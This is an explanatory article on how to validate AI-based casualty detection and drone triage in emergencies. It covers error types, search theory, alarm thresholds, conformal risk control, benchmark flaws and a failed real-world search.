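# Validating AI-based scene assessment in emergency response

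## What automated scene assessment does and how its errors reach patients

Automated scene assessment uses software to turn sensor data from an emergency into statements about who is there, what condition they are in and what is damaged. The data may come from drones, ground robots, satellites or telephone calls. Dispatchers, commanders, search teams and medics use the results to decide where to go and whom to treat first. Validating such a system means gathering evidence that its statements are accurate enough, under real incident conditions, for these people to act on.

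By February 2026, more than 1,000 US public safety agencies held waivers for programmes that send a drone ahead of the first crew, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). Tucson's police and fire departments expect their drones to reach a scene in two to three minutes, according to EMS1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026). These drones can be useful with only a pilot watching the video, but most systems that try to judge injuries from the images are still research prototypes.

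### One casualty, from camera to medic

Suppose a coach rolls down an embankment at night and ten passengers end up in the grass around it. One man is bleeding heavily from the thigh and is awake but cannot stand. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Pennsylvania system for this sort of scene. The team built it for the Triage Challenge, a contest in staged disasters run by the US military research agency DARPA.

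A drone flies over first. A detector, a neural network trained to draw boxes around people, searches each frame, using thermal images at night. If a torn-off seat hides someone, the detector draws no box. A ground robot can still open a record for that person if it comes across them by chance, but nothing directs it there.

Software then projects the centre of each box onto the ground, using the drone's GPS position and the camera's angle, and treats detections within 2 metres of each other as one casualty. This stops it from counting one person several times as the drone passes back and forth, but it can also merge two people lying side by side into one marker. A medic who walks there will find both, but until then the commander has too low a count and may send too few ambulances.

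Tracking software can also confuse one person with another. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for battlefield use that combines drone video with heart and breathing sensors worn by the people on the ground. When people overlapped, swapped places or left the frame and came back, the software changed their identity labels. Without a correction step, one person's vital signs would have gone into another person's record. At the coach, such an error would record the bleeding man's racing pulse as his neighbour's.

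Next a ground robot drives up and records ten to fifteen seconds of data to estimate heart and breathing rates. In its first year the Pennsylvania team deployed a heart-rate network whose output often looked reasonable compared with a chest-worn sensor's readings. Further analysis suggested it tended to give 72 to 78 beats a minute whatever the true rate. The breathing estimates also clustered around the average, and the system fell back on them whenever the radar produced no result. The system could therefore report a normal reading for a patient in distress whom the equipment had failed to measure.

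Image models then answer yes-or-no questions about injuries. The three models that Hughes and colleagues compared were right 69 to 84% of the time on head trauma. On severe bleeding, which is what will kill this man, they were right 44 to 51% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

Finally, the medic's phone shows a map with a coloured icon for each casualty. Tapping an icon opens the full report and a photograph. The colour alone does not show that the pulse was a default value and the bleeding assessment was a guess, so a medic who sees yellow for this man and red for three others will sensibly go to the others.

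Designers can fill gaps in the chain by inference, which helps but can also give the medic wrong entries in place of blanks. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, scored a robot on nine findings for each of 20 staged casualties, 180 entries in all. Its vision models alone filled 55 entries and got 25 right. The team then added a Bayesian network, a model of how likely one finding is given another, with probabilities drawn from interviews with three emergency medicine experts. The combined system filled 171 entries and got 96 right. Correct entries rose from 14% to 53% of the total, but the number of wrong entries also rose, from 30 to 75. A medic may not check a wrong entry, whereas a blank prompts her to look for herself. Rusiecki and colleagues also warn that a small mistake in one module could cascade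 into a large one at the end, although they did not see this in their runs.

### Triage, and how to do it from the air

Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need care when there are too few responders to treat everyone. One widely used method, START, sorts people into immediate (red), delayed (yellow), minor (green) and dead or expected to die (black). A responder checks breathing, circulation and mental state, which should take less than 60 seconds per patient, according to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, a review of how accurately people apply START.

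A drone cannot feel for a pulse, so remote triage needs different questions. Álvarez-García, Cámara-Anguita and colleagues (2021), in *Development of the Aerial Remote Triage System using drones*, propose a procedure for a drone with a camera and a loudspeaker. A broadcast message first asks those who can walk to stand and those who cannot to make some movement. Assessment starts with the people who do not respond, and goes through four questions in order:

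1. Is there major bleeding? If so, the casualty is red, and the loudspeaker tells the casualty or a bystander to press on the wound.
2. Can the person walk? If so, green.
3. Is the person conscious, meaning that he or she responds to the messages? If so, yellow.
4. Does an unconscious person show signs of life, such as movement, breathing or coughing? If so, red. If not, violet.

Violet stands for a suspected death that someone must check in person. An earlier version used black, and the designers dropped it because they did not consider it ethical to classify a person as dead from a distance.

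Each "yes" settles the category, so an early mistake is hard to correct. If the operator overlooks the blood, the man from the coach is classified as yellow, or would be green if he could stagger a few steps. Blood loss is difficult to judge by eye. Álvarez-García and colleagues cite research in which lay viewers of short videos overestimated small losses and underestimated large ones, with similar results for clinicians. Breathing is also hard to judge. In another study they cite, assessment from a hovering drone got breathing wrong for 29.6% of people lying face up and 36.1% of those lying face down. For an unconscious casualty, that error can change the category from red to violet or from violet to red.

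The 15 experts who reviewed the procedure liked the general idea but did not reach the required level of agreement on the order of the questions. Some wanted the question about walking to come first, so that people could move to safety. After watching drone footage, the experts split evenly on whether such footage helps identify breathing in an unconscious person. The designers call the procedure mostly theoretical until someone tests it in simulations and then in real incidents.

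A newer algorithm, proposed in *Aerial Innovation in Field Triage* (2026), relies more heavily on measurement. A panel of emergency physicians agreed on a pulse of 30 beats a minute as the line between "emergency" and "dead", and 100 as the line between "immediate" and "delayed". This algorithm also has yet to be validated. Under its thresholds, a patient's category can depend heavily on one sensor. For example, a heart-rate network that always outputs 72 to 78 would never put anyone on the "immediate" side of the 100 line.

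### The terms for error

The table applies the standard terms to the coach crash, assuming the map shows eight markers, six on passengers and two on hot engine parts.

| Term | Meaning | At the coach crash |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The reference record of what was really present | A full headcount finds ten passengers |
| Miss (false negative) | A person, injury or hazard that is present but not reported | Four passengers have no marker |
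| False alarm (false positive) | A report of something that is not there | Two markers lead to engine parts |
| Recall (sensitivity) | The share of those present that the system reports | Six of ten, or 60% |
| Precision | The share of reports that are correct | Six of eight, or 75% |
| Under-triage | Ranking a casualty as less urgent than they are | The bleeding man gets yellow |
| Over-triage | Ranking a casualty as more urgent than they are | A passenger with a sprained wrist and someone else's blood on his shirt gets red |
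| Automation bias | The tendency to follow an output, or to take its silence as an all-clear, without enough checking | A medic sees no markers beyond the hedge and does not look there |

Recall and precision can differ widely, and a single accuracy figure hides the difference. *Automated Unmanned Aerial System for Camera-Based Semi-Automatic Triage Categorization* (Mösch, Pokee and colleagues, 2024) tested a drone on 15 healthy volunteers, some of whom breathed very fast or very slowly on request. The system raised no false alarms about breathing, so its precision there was perfect, but it missed 22% of the critical breathing rates and 25% of the critical heart rates. Overall triage accuracy was still 93%, partly because pose and movement were easy to read and compensated for the errors in vital signs. Mösch and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy could drop to 75% if heart rate were a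 casualty's only sign of danger.

Ground truth is less certain for triage than for a headcount because urgency is a matter of judgment. In *A novel laypeople mass-casualty assessment algorithm*, the "gold standard" category for each simulated patient was the consensus of a group of emergency physicians. Human responders do not always match such standards either. In *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, a study of simulated incidents, responders chose the expected category 83.6% of the time, over-triaged 12.6% of the time and under-triaged 3.7% of the time.

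Over-triage takes crews and hospital beds from people who need them more, while under-triage harms the casualty directly. *Right patient to the right place* (Choi, Huh and colleagues, 2025) examined severely injured patients in a Korean province and counted as under-triaged those whom ambulance crews had not taken straight to the trauma centre. It matched 484 of these patients with 484 correctly triaged ones of similar age, sex, blood pressure and injury. In hospital, 20% of the under-triaged patients died, against 13% of the others. The under-triaged patients took a median of 108 minutes to reach the trauma centre, against 49 for the others. The study cannot prove that this delay caused the extra deaths, and the errors were made by people rather than software, but a wrong colour on a map would harm patients through the same sort of delay.

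### Why a missed person is so hard to notice

Crews tend to catch false alarms when they respond to them. Someone walks to the marker, finds an engine part and reports it. The trip takes minutes that someone else may badly need, but the crew now knows about the error and may trust the next marker a little less.

A missed person produces no such event. The map is empty at that spot, as it would be if nobody were there, if the drone had not yet flown over, or if the result had not come through. The Pennsylvania robots, for example, store their findings and send them only when the radio link is strong. In the trials by Rusiecki and colleagues, the robots missed one of the 20 casualties. The team knew this because the organisers had placed every casualty and kept a list. At a real crash on a public road there may be no list, and responders may learn of the miss only when a relative calls or a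 searcher walks the field the next morning.

Records from real incidents tend to make a system look better than it is, because crews log the false alarms they investigate, but nobody counts what the system misses unless someone searches the same area independently.

Time pressure then removes many of the checks that would otherwise catch a mistake. In a hospital, a doctor who doubts a scan can look again, ask a colleague or come back to it later. At a mass-casualty scene, each patient gets a minute or two. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* cites a mean of 147 seconds for the response to the 2016 attack in Nice. Losing the chance to consult seems to matter. As the Korean trauma centre expanded a hotline that let ambulance crews talk to a trauma surgeon, under-triage fell from 32.7% to 6.3% over six years, though training and the wider trauma system also changed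 in that period, so the fall can't all be attributed to the hotline.

Designers of automated systems usually name a person as the final safeguard. In Mösch and colleagues' scheme, the emergency physician in charge sees the proposed category and the video and decides whether to follow the proposal. This safeguard works only if the physician has time to watch the video.

### Four things one can validate

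A claim that a system "works" may refer to the detector, the whole system, the human-machine team or patient outcomes. Each needs its own evidence, because a good result for one does not imply a good result for the next.

A detector test measures whether one component gives the right answer on labelled data. Ahmad and colleagues report 85.7% accuracy at recognising actions such as limping, collapsing or holding an injured arm. Healthy cadets acted out the injuries. The accuracies of the combined video-and-sensor models are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests a very small test set. Even a much larger test would not show whether the drone finds the casualty or assigns the result to the right person.

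Testing the whole system means sending it into a scene and scoring the map it produces. At this stage, lost casualties, failed radio links and merged markers begin to affect the score. The score still doesn't measure what a medic does with the map.

Evaluating the human-machine team means comparing how well responders perform with and without the system. Their performance may not improve even when the equipment works. *Drone Applications for Emergency and Urgent Care*, a systematic review, describes a trial by Jain and colleagues in which the group using drones took longer to complete triage than the group using the usual method, and was no more accurate. Systems can also rank differently on team performance than on separate skills. According to DARPA's results for the 2026 Triage Challenge finals, a team called DART won three of the four prizes for separate skills, such as finding casualties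 and assessing trauma, but RoboScout won the prize for most lives saved alongside medics.

Whether patients fare better is the most important question and the hardest to study. Faster triage may not save anyone if there is no ambulance to send or the hospital is full. *Unmanned aerial vehicles in prehospital emergency care* (Zhang, Cao and Ye, 2026) reviews 53 studies of drones in emergency medicine. Some of the work on delivering defibrillators and antivenom reports survival, but Zhang, Cao and Ye still call for large studies of overall clinical impact in real conditions. The triage systems described above have so far been tested on volunteers, actors and manikins.

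## What probability theory says about missed people

When a drone crew flies over a field and sees nobody, that is some evidence that nobody is there. The evidence is stronger if the crew and its software would usually spot a person who was present. Search theory, the mathematics of looking for lost things, lets a planner calculate how strong it is. B. O. Koopman developed the theory during the Second World War in a US Navy research group hunting German submarines, and the US Coast Guard adapted it for civilian rescue in the 1950s. Maritime rescue services around the world still use it.

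In *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, a report for the Coast Guard, Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003) reviewed land search manuals and concluded that nobody appeared to have made a comprehensive attempt to apply search theory on land. They argue that doing so would save lives, and cite a US Navy comparison. In one of its six cases, crews using a planning program based on the theory succeeded in 73% of 48 searches, compared with 32% of 157 searches planned by hand. The other five cases had similar results. The comparison was not a controlled trial, because crews chose when to use the program, but they tended to use it for the harder searches.

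### What an empty search is worth

A planner gives each sector of the map a probability that the missing person is there. The probability of detection is the chance that a search of the sector finds the person if they are there. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the search succeeds.

Suppose the coach company's list shows one passenger still missing, and the planner puts the probability that he is in the wood below the road at 0.30. A drone searches the wood and its software reports nobody. Either he was somewhere else all along, which has a probability of 0.70, or he was in the wood and the drone missed him, which has a probability of 0.30 × (1 − d), where d is the probability of detection. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that he is in the wood:

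0.30 × (1 − d) / (0.70 + 0.30 × (1 − d))

If d is 0.8, this comes to 0.06 / 0.76, or about 0.08. If d is really 0.4, it comes to 0.18 / 0.88, or about 0.20.

Suppose the planner had also given a probability of 0.15 to a quarry that is as easy to search as the wood. If she believes that d is 0.8, the quarry's probability rises to 0.20 and the wood's falls to 0.08, so she sends the next team to the quarry. With the true value of 0.4, the wood would be at 0.20 and the quarry at 0.17, so the team should have gone back to the wood. Overestimating d can therefore lead a planner to move searchers away from a man the detector has missed.

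Cooper and colleagues leave out the division, so in their scheme the wood's value drops from 0.30 to 0.06. The ranking of sectors is the same, because the division would change every sector by the same factor, but 0.06 is no longer the probability that he is in the wood. The ranking can also be wrong if the probabilities used to produce it are inaccurate. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) gives examples in which a search plan that is optimal under the planner's own probabilities is not optimal under the true ones.

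Koopman's method calculates d, the probability of detection, from the sweep width, which measures how wide a strip a given searcher or sensor effectively clears for a given target in given conditions. The coverage, C, is the sweep width multiplied by the distance travelled and divided by the area of the sector. For searchers who follow irregular paths, d is then 1 − e^(−C). A coverage of 1 gives 63% and a coverage of 2 gives 86%, so flying twice as far does not double the chance of detection. By this formula, a planner who thinks that d is 0.8 when it is 0.4 has overestimated the sweep width about threefold. That could easily happen if the sweep width came from a trial with people in bright jackets standing on short grass.

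Often no one has measured the probability of detection, d. *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* (Koester, Cooper and colleagues, 2004) notes that land search planners had to rely on subjective estimates, either their own or the searchers'. Drones have not solved this problem. In *Norwegian Police Drone Search Techniques in SAR Operations*, Nilsen describes flight patterns that the Norwegian police designed to raise the probability of detection. The most thorough pattern crosses the same ground from four directions, because a tree that hides someone on one pass may not on the next. Finds per drone pilot rose from 0.11 a year in the trial period to 0.88 in 2023, but Nilsen calls the connection with the new patterns anecdotal. He also acknowledges that the police lack figures for the probability of detection across terrains and thermal conditions.

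A detector's recall can be measured. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) measured it in an initial experiment and used the result to predict how a later search would progress. On the first flight, actual detections followed the same trend as the prediction.

Two drone passes that each have a 40% chance of finding a missing man have a 64% chance together, but only if the passes are independent. If he is lying under a dense tree and the drone's camera points straight down both times, the second pass adds almost nothing. Similarly, a person checking the AI's work may add less than an independent check would, because both may miss the same people.

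### Where to set the alarm

A detector gives each candidate in an image a score, and the software reports only those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. The best setting depends on how bad each error is.

Let p be the probability that a candidate is a real person, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Reporting the candidate has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the report is wrong with probability 1 − p. Suppressing it has an expected cost of p × M. Reporting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is no larger than p × M, which rearranges to:

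report if p ≥ F / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm sends a crew on a ten-minute walk, and the service judges a missed casualty to be as bad as 49 such walks. The threshold for reporting is then 1 / (1 + 49), or 2%. The software should therefore report a shape in a ditch with a 5% chance of being a person, because reporting it wastes an expected 0.95 walks, while not reporting it does expected harm equal to 2.45 walks. For shapes right at the 2% threshold, crews would make 50 walks on average for each person they found, which follows directly from judging one missed casualty to be as bad as 49 wasted walks.

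One objection to the formula is that nobody agrees on how to weigh a missed person against a false alarm. A commander with two crews and a burning vehicle will value ten minutes differently from a commander with twenty crews. Missing a passenger with a broken wrist does less harm than missing one who is bleeding to death. The harm from a false alarm also changes during the incident, because the fiftieth may take a crew that is needed elsewhere, but the formula gives every false alarm the same weight.

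Every threshold implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, so no one can avoid making that choice. Developers often pick the threshold that maximises the F1 score, a single figure that combines precision and recall. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) calculated that, on the road images they used, this treats one missed object as about as bad as 1.8 false alarms. Few people would accept that ratio for a casualty, but developers who choose the threshold this way adopt a ratio without having to defend it.

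Disagreement may also matter less than it seems. If one officer thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 100 times as bad, their thresholds are 4.8% and 1.0%, and they disagree only about candidates between those values. A supplier could report misses and false alarms at several ratios, as Taylor and colleagues plan to do for ratios from 1 to 100, and let each service choose. The objection about scarce crews is harder to answer, because a fixed ratio cannot account for how many markers are still waiting to be visited.

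Reducing the effort spent on each false alarm can ease the trade-off. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search system with two thresholds. Above the higher one, the drone stops and alerts the operator. Between the two, it scans further around the suspected person, and the operator can look if she has time. If the score stays below the higher threshold after the extra scanning, the drone drops the candidate. Checking a doubtful shape then takes some flying time, and a crew doesn't have to walk to it, but the drone can still drop a real person at this step.

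The cost formula also needs p to be a real probability, and a detector's raw score usually isn't one. If a model is calibrated, about one in ten of the candidates it scores at 10% should be real. Taylor and colleagues trained a model to convert a detector's outputs into such probabilities and found it well calibrated on road images similar to its training data. In fog, its probabilities were too low, and 17% of the candidates it scored at about 9% were real. A threshold applied to those figures would discard objects that should be kept under the agreed costs. The detector also proposed no candidate at all for 11 to 18% of objects in their data, and no threshold can recover those.

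### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a supplier tests a system on 20 casualties and it finds all of them. The miss rate in the test is zero, but a system that misses one person in ten would still have a 12% chance of a perfect score on 20 people. To see what the test rules out, let m be the true miss rate. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one tells nothing about the result of another, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

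m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent trials, no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a system misses no one in n independent tests, each with a person to find, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3 divided by n. If the true miss rate were above that bound, n tests with no misses would happen less than one time in twenty.

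Supporting a claim that the miss rate is at most 5% takes 59 trials with no misses, 93 with one miss, or 124 with two. Rusiecki and colleagues' robots had one miss in 20, which puts the upper bound on their miss rate at about 22%. These numbers apply to one set of conditions at a time, so a service that wants the 5% claim to hold separately by day, at night, in rain and in smoke needs at least 59 trials without a miss in each.

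Counting every video frame as a separate trial makes the upper bound on the miss rate far too low. At 30 frames a second, ten seconds of footage of each of 20 people gives 6,000 images, and with 6,000 successes the formula would give an upper bound of 0.05%. But the frames of one person share the same clothes, pose, background and light. If the software can't tell a brown coat from dead bracken in one frame, it will probably fail in the next 299 as well. The number of independent trials is therefore close to 20, and the bound is close to 14%. The bound may be even higher if all 20 people lay in the same field on the same afternoon.

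In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) examined a public set of 2,898 thermal drone images and inferred from the file identifiers that they came from 39 blocks of recording. All 39 blocks had frames in both the published training set and the published test set, so a detector could be tested on near-copies of its training images. With thresholds set for the same rate of false alarms, their detector found 32.7% of people using the published split and 12.3% when tested on whole blocks kept out of training. Venkat and Anjali call the comparison exploratory and do not attribute the whole gap to near-copies. They also found that 66 of the 103 test images in one repackaged release of another well-known set were exact duplicates of training images.

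Counting people at the same location as independent also makes results look more precise than they are. A standard detector found 45.1% of the 3,091 people labelled in mountain search images from 15 locations. Treating each person as a separate trial would give a 95% interval of roughly 43 to 47%. Venkat and Anjali resampled whole locations instead and got an interval of 38 to 61%. The wider interval is a better guide for a team searching a new location.

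### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The cost rule sets the threshold according to how serious each kind of error is, but it doesn't fix the miss rate. A service may prefer to fix the miss rate and accept however many false alarms result. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to do this for any detector and any data distribution. For a target miss rate of 5%, the method works as follows.

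1. Collect n calibration cases, each with a person whose presence is known, that played no part in training the detector. Say there are 199.
2. Run the detector on all of them and record its score for each person.
3. Start with a high threshold, at which the detector misses many people, and lower it step by step. The number of misses can only fall or stay the same.
4. Stop at the highest threshold for which (misses + 1) / (n + 1) is at or below the target. With 199 cases, nine misses give 10 / 200, which is exactly 5%.
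5. Fix that threshold and use it on new cases.

The added 1 counts the next case as a miss. If that case is the same sort as the 199 old ones, then once all 200 are mixed together, it is equally likely to be any of them. The threshold allows at most ten misses among the 200, even if the new case is one of them, so the chance that the new case is a miss is at most 10 in 200. Where an image contains several people, the method adds up the share of people the detector missed in each image instead of counting whole misses.

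With conformal risk control, 19 calibration cases with no misses are enough to reach the 5% target, since 1 / 20 is 5%, whereas the zero-miss formula required 59. The bound from 59 trials holds with 95% confidence for one particular system at one particular threshold. Conformal risk control keeps the miss rate to 5% on average, over all the calibration sets the tester might have collected as well as over new cases. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too high. With 199 independent cases and nine misses, the true miss rate will exceed 7% about one time in ten. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to medical images of polyps with a target of 10%, the average over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.9%, and individual splits typically differed from it by about one percentage point.

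The guarantee is also an average over people. Suppose 180 of 200 casualties lie in the open and 20 are under blankets or debris. A detector that misses four in the open and six under cover meets the 5% target exactly, but it misses 30% of those under cover, who are the hardest to see and may well need the search most.

When the method is applied to object detection, its guarantee does not always cover missed people. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the reporting threshold first, then how far to enlarge each box and how many labels to attach to it. Because the threshold is part of the procedure, people the detector failed to report can count as errors. Other methods guarantee only the boxes. For instance, *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues,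 2025) quantifies how reliably a landing system locates a runway in aerial images. A similar guarantee on a casualty detector could hold even if the detector missed half the casualties. A buyer who reads "95% guaranteed" should ask whether unreported people count as errors.

A guarantee on misses does not limit false alarms. Controlling a mixture of the two is harder, because the mixture can go up or down as the threshold falls, and the original proof does not cover that case. Two papers from 2026 extend the theory to it. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives guarantees for procedures whose output is stable, meaning it stays close to what a reference procedure would give on the full data. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the error exceeds the target by an amount of order √(log m / n), where m is the number of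 thresholds tried and n is the number of cases. With 100 thresholds and 199 cases, this is about 0.15, three times the 5% target, so a small field trial would give little assurance.

Better training can reduce the false alarms that result from limiting misses. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reports a method that takes the miss target into account while fine-tuning the model. On tumour images, it cut the false positive rate by 23 to 42% on average while still controlling misses.

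### When the next disaster is different

The whole argument depends on the new case being the same sort of case as the old ones. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. Disasters tend to differ from whatever came before. For example, a flood at night is not exchangeable with photographs of sunny hillsides.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a limit on the expected miss rate when the calibration cases and the new case come from different distributions. The limit is the target plus the sum, over all calibration cases, of the distance between each case's distribution and that of the new case, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 199 calibration cases and a distance of only 0.001 each, the limit rises from 5% to about 25%. With a distance of 0.01 each, it exceeds 100% and so rules out nothing. The actual miss rate may be much lower than these worst-case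 limits, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

One response is to give more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new incident. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee if the weights are right and a given image means the same thing in both settings. Estimating the weights needs only unlabelled images, which the first minutes of a flight could supply. But weighting cannot help if the calibration set contains nothing similar to the new incident, for example if all 199 cases come from daylight and the incident happens at night. Weights based on a guess about similarity are easier to get, but they give no usable guarantee because the size of the remaining error is unknown.

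Another reply is to calibrate separately for each condition. Taylor and colleagues tried this on road images with a lenient miss target of 20%. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Separate night-time thresholds brought the miss rate back to the target but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. On a drone flight that yields 100 distinct images, that would mean thousands of false markers, more than any crew could check. On a different set of images, taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds produced a more manageable 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. The approach can therefore work, provided that the detector can still detect some objects and someone has already collected labelled cases for the condition. No such cases exist for a type of disaster that nobody has filmed before. Incident records seldom supply them afterwards, because estimating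 what everyone missed takes at least two independent sources.

Uncertain ground truth also increases the number of false alarms needed to meet a miss target. Taylor and colleagues review a study by Hulsman and colleagues on finding nodules in lung scans. A 10% miss target led to 2.25 false alarms per scan where at least three expert readers had marked a nodule, but 118 on the set with the least agreement among readers. Triage categories also depend on judgement, so a guarantee on under-triage could lead to a lot of over-triage even in perfect weather.

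Sometimes a detector can no longer detect people, and no choice of threshold helps. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) set thresholds for three detectors on clear images, then darkened the test images to simulate dim dusk. All three found nobody, and a measure that does not depend on the threshold also fell sharply. On 300 real night-time drone images containing 759 people, the detectors found only two. A planner who kept using the daytime probability of detection would have ruled out sectors where people had been missed.

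## Tests on labelled images and in outdoor searches

Most of the evidence about person detectors comes from image benchmarks, which are sets of photographs in which annotators have drawn a box around every person they can see. Developers train a detector on some of the photographs and score it on the rest. These tests are cheap and anyone can repeat them, but they measure only how well the detector finds people in photographs. An outdoor search for volunteers or dummies also tests whether the drone flies over the right place and whether its camera can take usable pictures in the weather that day.

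### Scoring a detector

Scoring software compares each box the detector draws with the annotators' boxes, usually by intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection normally counts as correct if this is at least 0.5. If a person's labelled box is 40 pixels square, a predicted box of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far left scores 0.6 and passes. One that sits 14 pixels too far left scores 0.48, so the benchmark records both a false alarm and a miss. A crew walking to the spot would not notice the difference between the two predictions, which is 8 cm if each pixel covers 2 cm of ground.

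Recall and precision both depend on the threshold, so researchers often combine them into average precision. They rank the detections by score, lower the threshold past one detection at a time, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve. A perfect detector gets 1. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average over every kind of object in the set, so it equals average precision if "person" is the only kind. *Real-Time Search and Rescue with Drones* (Ciccone and Ceruti, 2025) reports a mAP of 0.80 on HERIDAL, a set of wilderness photographs, when an overlap of 0.5 is enough for a detection to count as correct. The same model's mAP is 0.39 when averaged over ten minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. Its recall was 74%.

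One averaged score can hide the misses that matter most to a rescue service. Suppose one in ten people in a test set lies face down under branches, and a detector misses all of them but finds everyone else without a false alarm. Its average precision is 0.90, well above the 0.80 that Ciccone and Ceruti report. Some groups are also too small for a benchmark to show how well a detector finds them. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani sorted the 337 people in HERIDAL's test photographs by size, only five had bounding boxes smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. A detector could miss all five and lose just 1.5 percentage points of recall.

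Averages can also mislead when testing vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. Hughes and colleagues compared three of these models for the Pennsylvania robots, and on severe bleeding they did about as well as guessing. An accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model missed bleeding or reported it where there was none. Answering yes to every picture would miss no bleeding but send medics to everyone, while always answering no would avoid false alarms but miss all the bleeding. A useful test needs look-alike pictures, such as a man bleeding and a man with red paint on his trousers, and separate counts of missed bleeding and false alarms.

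### Who is in the pictures

Some aerial datasets label people as one kind of object among several, and others label only people. Most of the people-only datasets were made for search and rescue, according to the survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025). Of these, developers use HERIDAL and SARD most. HERIDAL has about 1,650 photographs of wild terrain, taken from 40 to 65 metres up, many of them during mountain search exercises. SARD has 1,981 frames of drone video, shot from lower down, in which actors play injured or lost people.

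Thermal sets are newer. *WiSARD* (2023) pairs colour and thermal images of wilderness. Its designers asked first responders what such a set should contain and aimed for a range of seasons, places and times of day. HIT-UAV, the thermal set whose published split puts images from the same recordings in both the training and test sets, has 12,312 labelled people. Developers also use VisDrone, a large general-purpose drone dataset. Ciccone and Ceruti raised their basic model's mAP on HERIDAL from 0.67 to 0.74 by training it on VisDrone first and then on HERIDAL.

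The people who pose for wilderness search-and-rescue image datasets do not look much like missing people. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) points out that the people pictured often wear bright, clean clothes and stand in the open or on a trail, and that some are holding drone controllers. Missing people tend to seek shelter and move to lower ground, and searchers often find them covered in mud. The datasets also tend to leave out backpacks and dropped clothing, or even count them as false alarms, although a search team would want to know about both.

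Every photograph in HERIDAL contains at least one person, whereas nearly every photograph from a real search contains no one. A detector that raises the same number of false alarms per image in both settings will therefore have far lower precision in a search than on the benchmark.

### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

Manzini and Murphy drew on their experience of the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker who went missing on a mountain trail in southern Nara, Japan, on 10 April 2023. The official search ended after three days. Her family then brought in private teams, whose drones took 128 photographs and 243 videos. Sampling the videos at two frames a second brought the total to 18,759 images, too many for anyone to inspect by hand in the time available.

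Manzini and Murphy trained EfficientDet, a standard detection network, on HERIDAL and ran it on small tiles cut from each image. They first sent out results from a partly trained version and later ran a version with about twice the training. They scored the final version on HERIDAL's test photographs only after the search had ended. It found 84% of people with 79% precision. Its average precision was 80% under the common scoring rule and 91.5% under a scheme proposed for search and rescue. The best published score under that scheme was 91.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

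The final version drew boxes in 1,377 of the images from Japan. Reviewers looked at every one of these images and passed four to the search teams. Many boxes were around branches, rocks and bushes, and a few around the coloured fringes that a lens produces near the edge of a photograph. The model also routinely failed to mark members of the search team. A second method, which needs no training and picks out pixels of unusual colour, flagged 5,234 images, but reviewers sent none of them to the search teams. Wu-Murad was still missing when Manzini and Murphy published their paper.

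Nobody knows whether she appears in any of the images, so the failure to find her is weak evidence of the software's recall. The searchers it missed are better evidence, because they were certainly in the images. But Manzini and Murphy did not count them, so the case shows only that a model with a near-record score could fail in the field, not how often it did.

The model did poorly partly because of the photographs it was given. In a companion paper, *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue*, Murphy and Manzini (2023) explain that it had been trained on HERIDAL to detect people about 64 pixels across, seen from directly above. The teams in Japan had filmed from many heights and angles at different times of day, over dense forest canopy, and had probably covered only a small part of the area. Murphy and Manzini knew of three real searches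 that had used such software. Only one succeeded, in Poland in 2021, and the missing man there was on his feet in open ground. They advise teams that plan to use a detector to take still photographs from directly above, around midday when shadows are short, and from a height at which people appear at the size the model was trained to detect.

### What has improved since 2023

Scores on HERIDAL have hardly changed. EfficientDet had an average precision of 0.80 in 2023, and Ciccone and Ceruti report the same figure in 2025, although the two teams divided the photographs differently. The newer model runs at about two images a second on a computer small enough for a drone to carry. The bigger change is that researchers now test detectors in unfamiliar places and bad conditions, which makes it clearer where the detectors fail.

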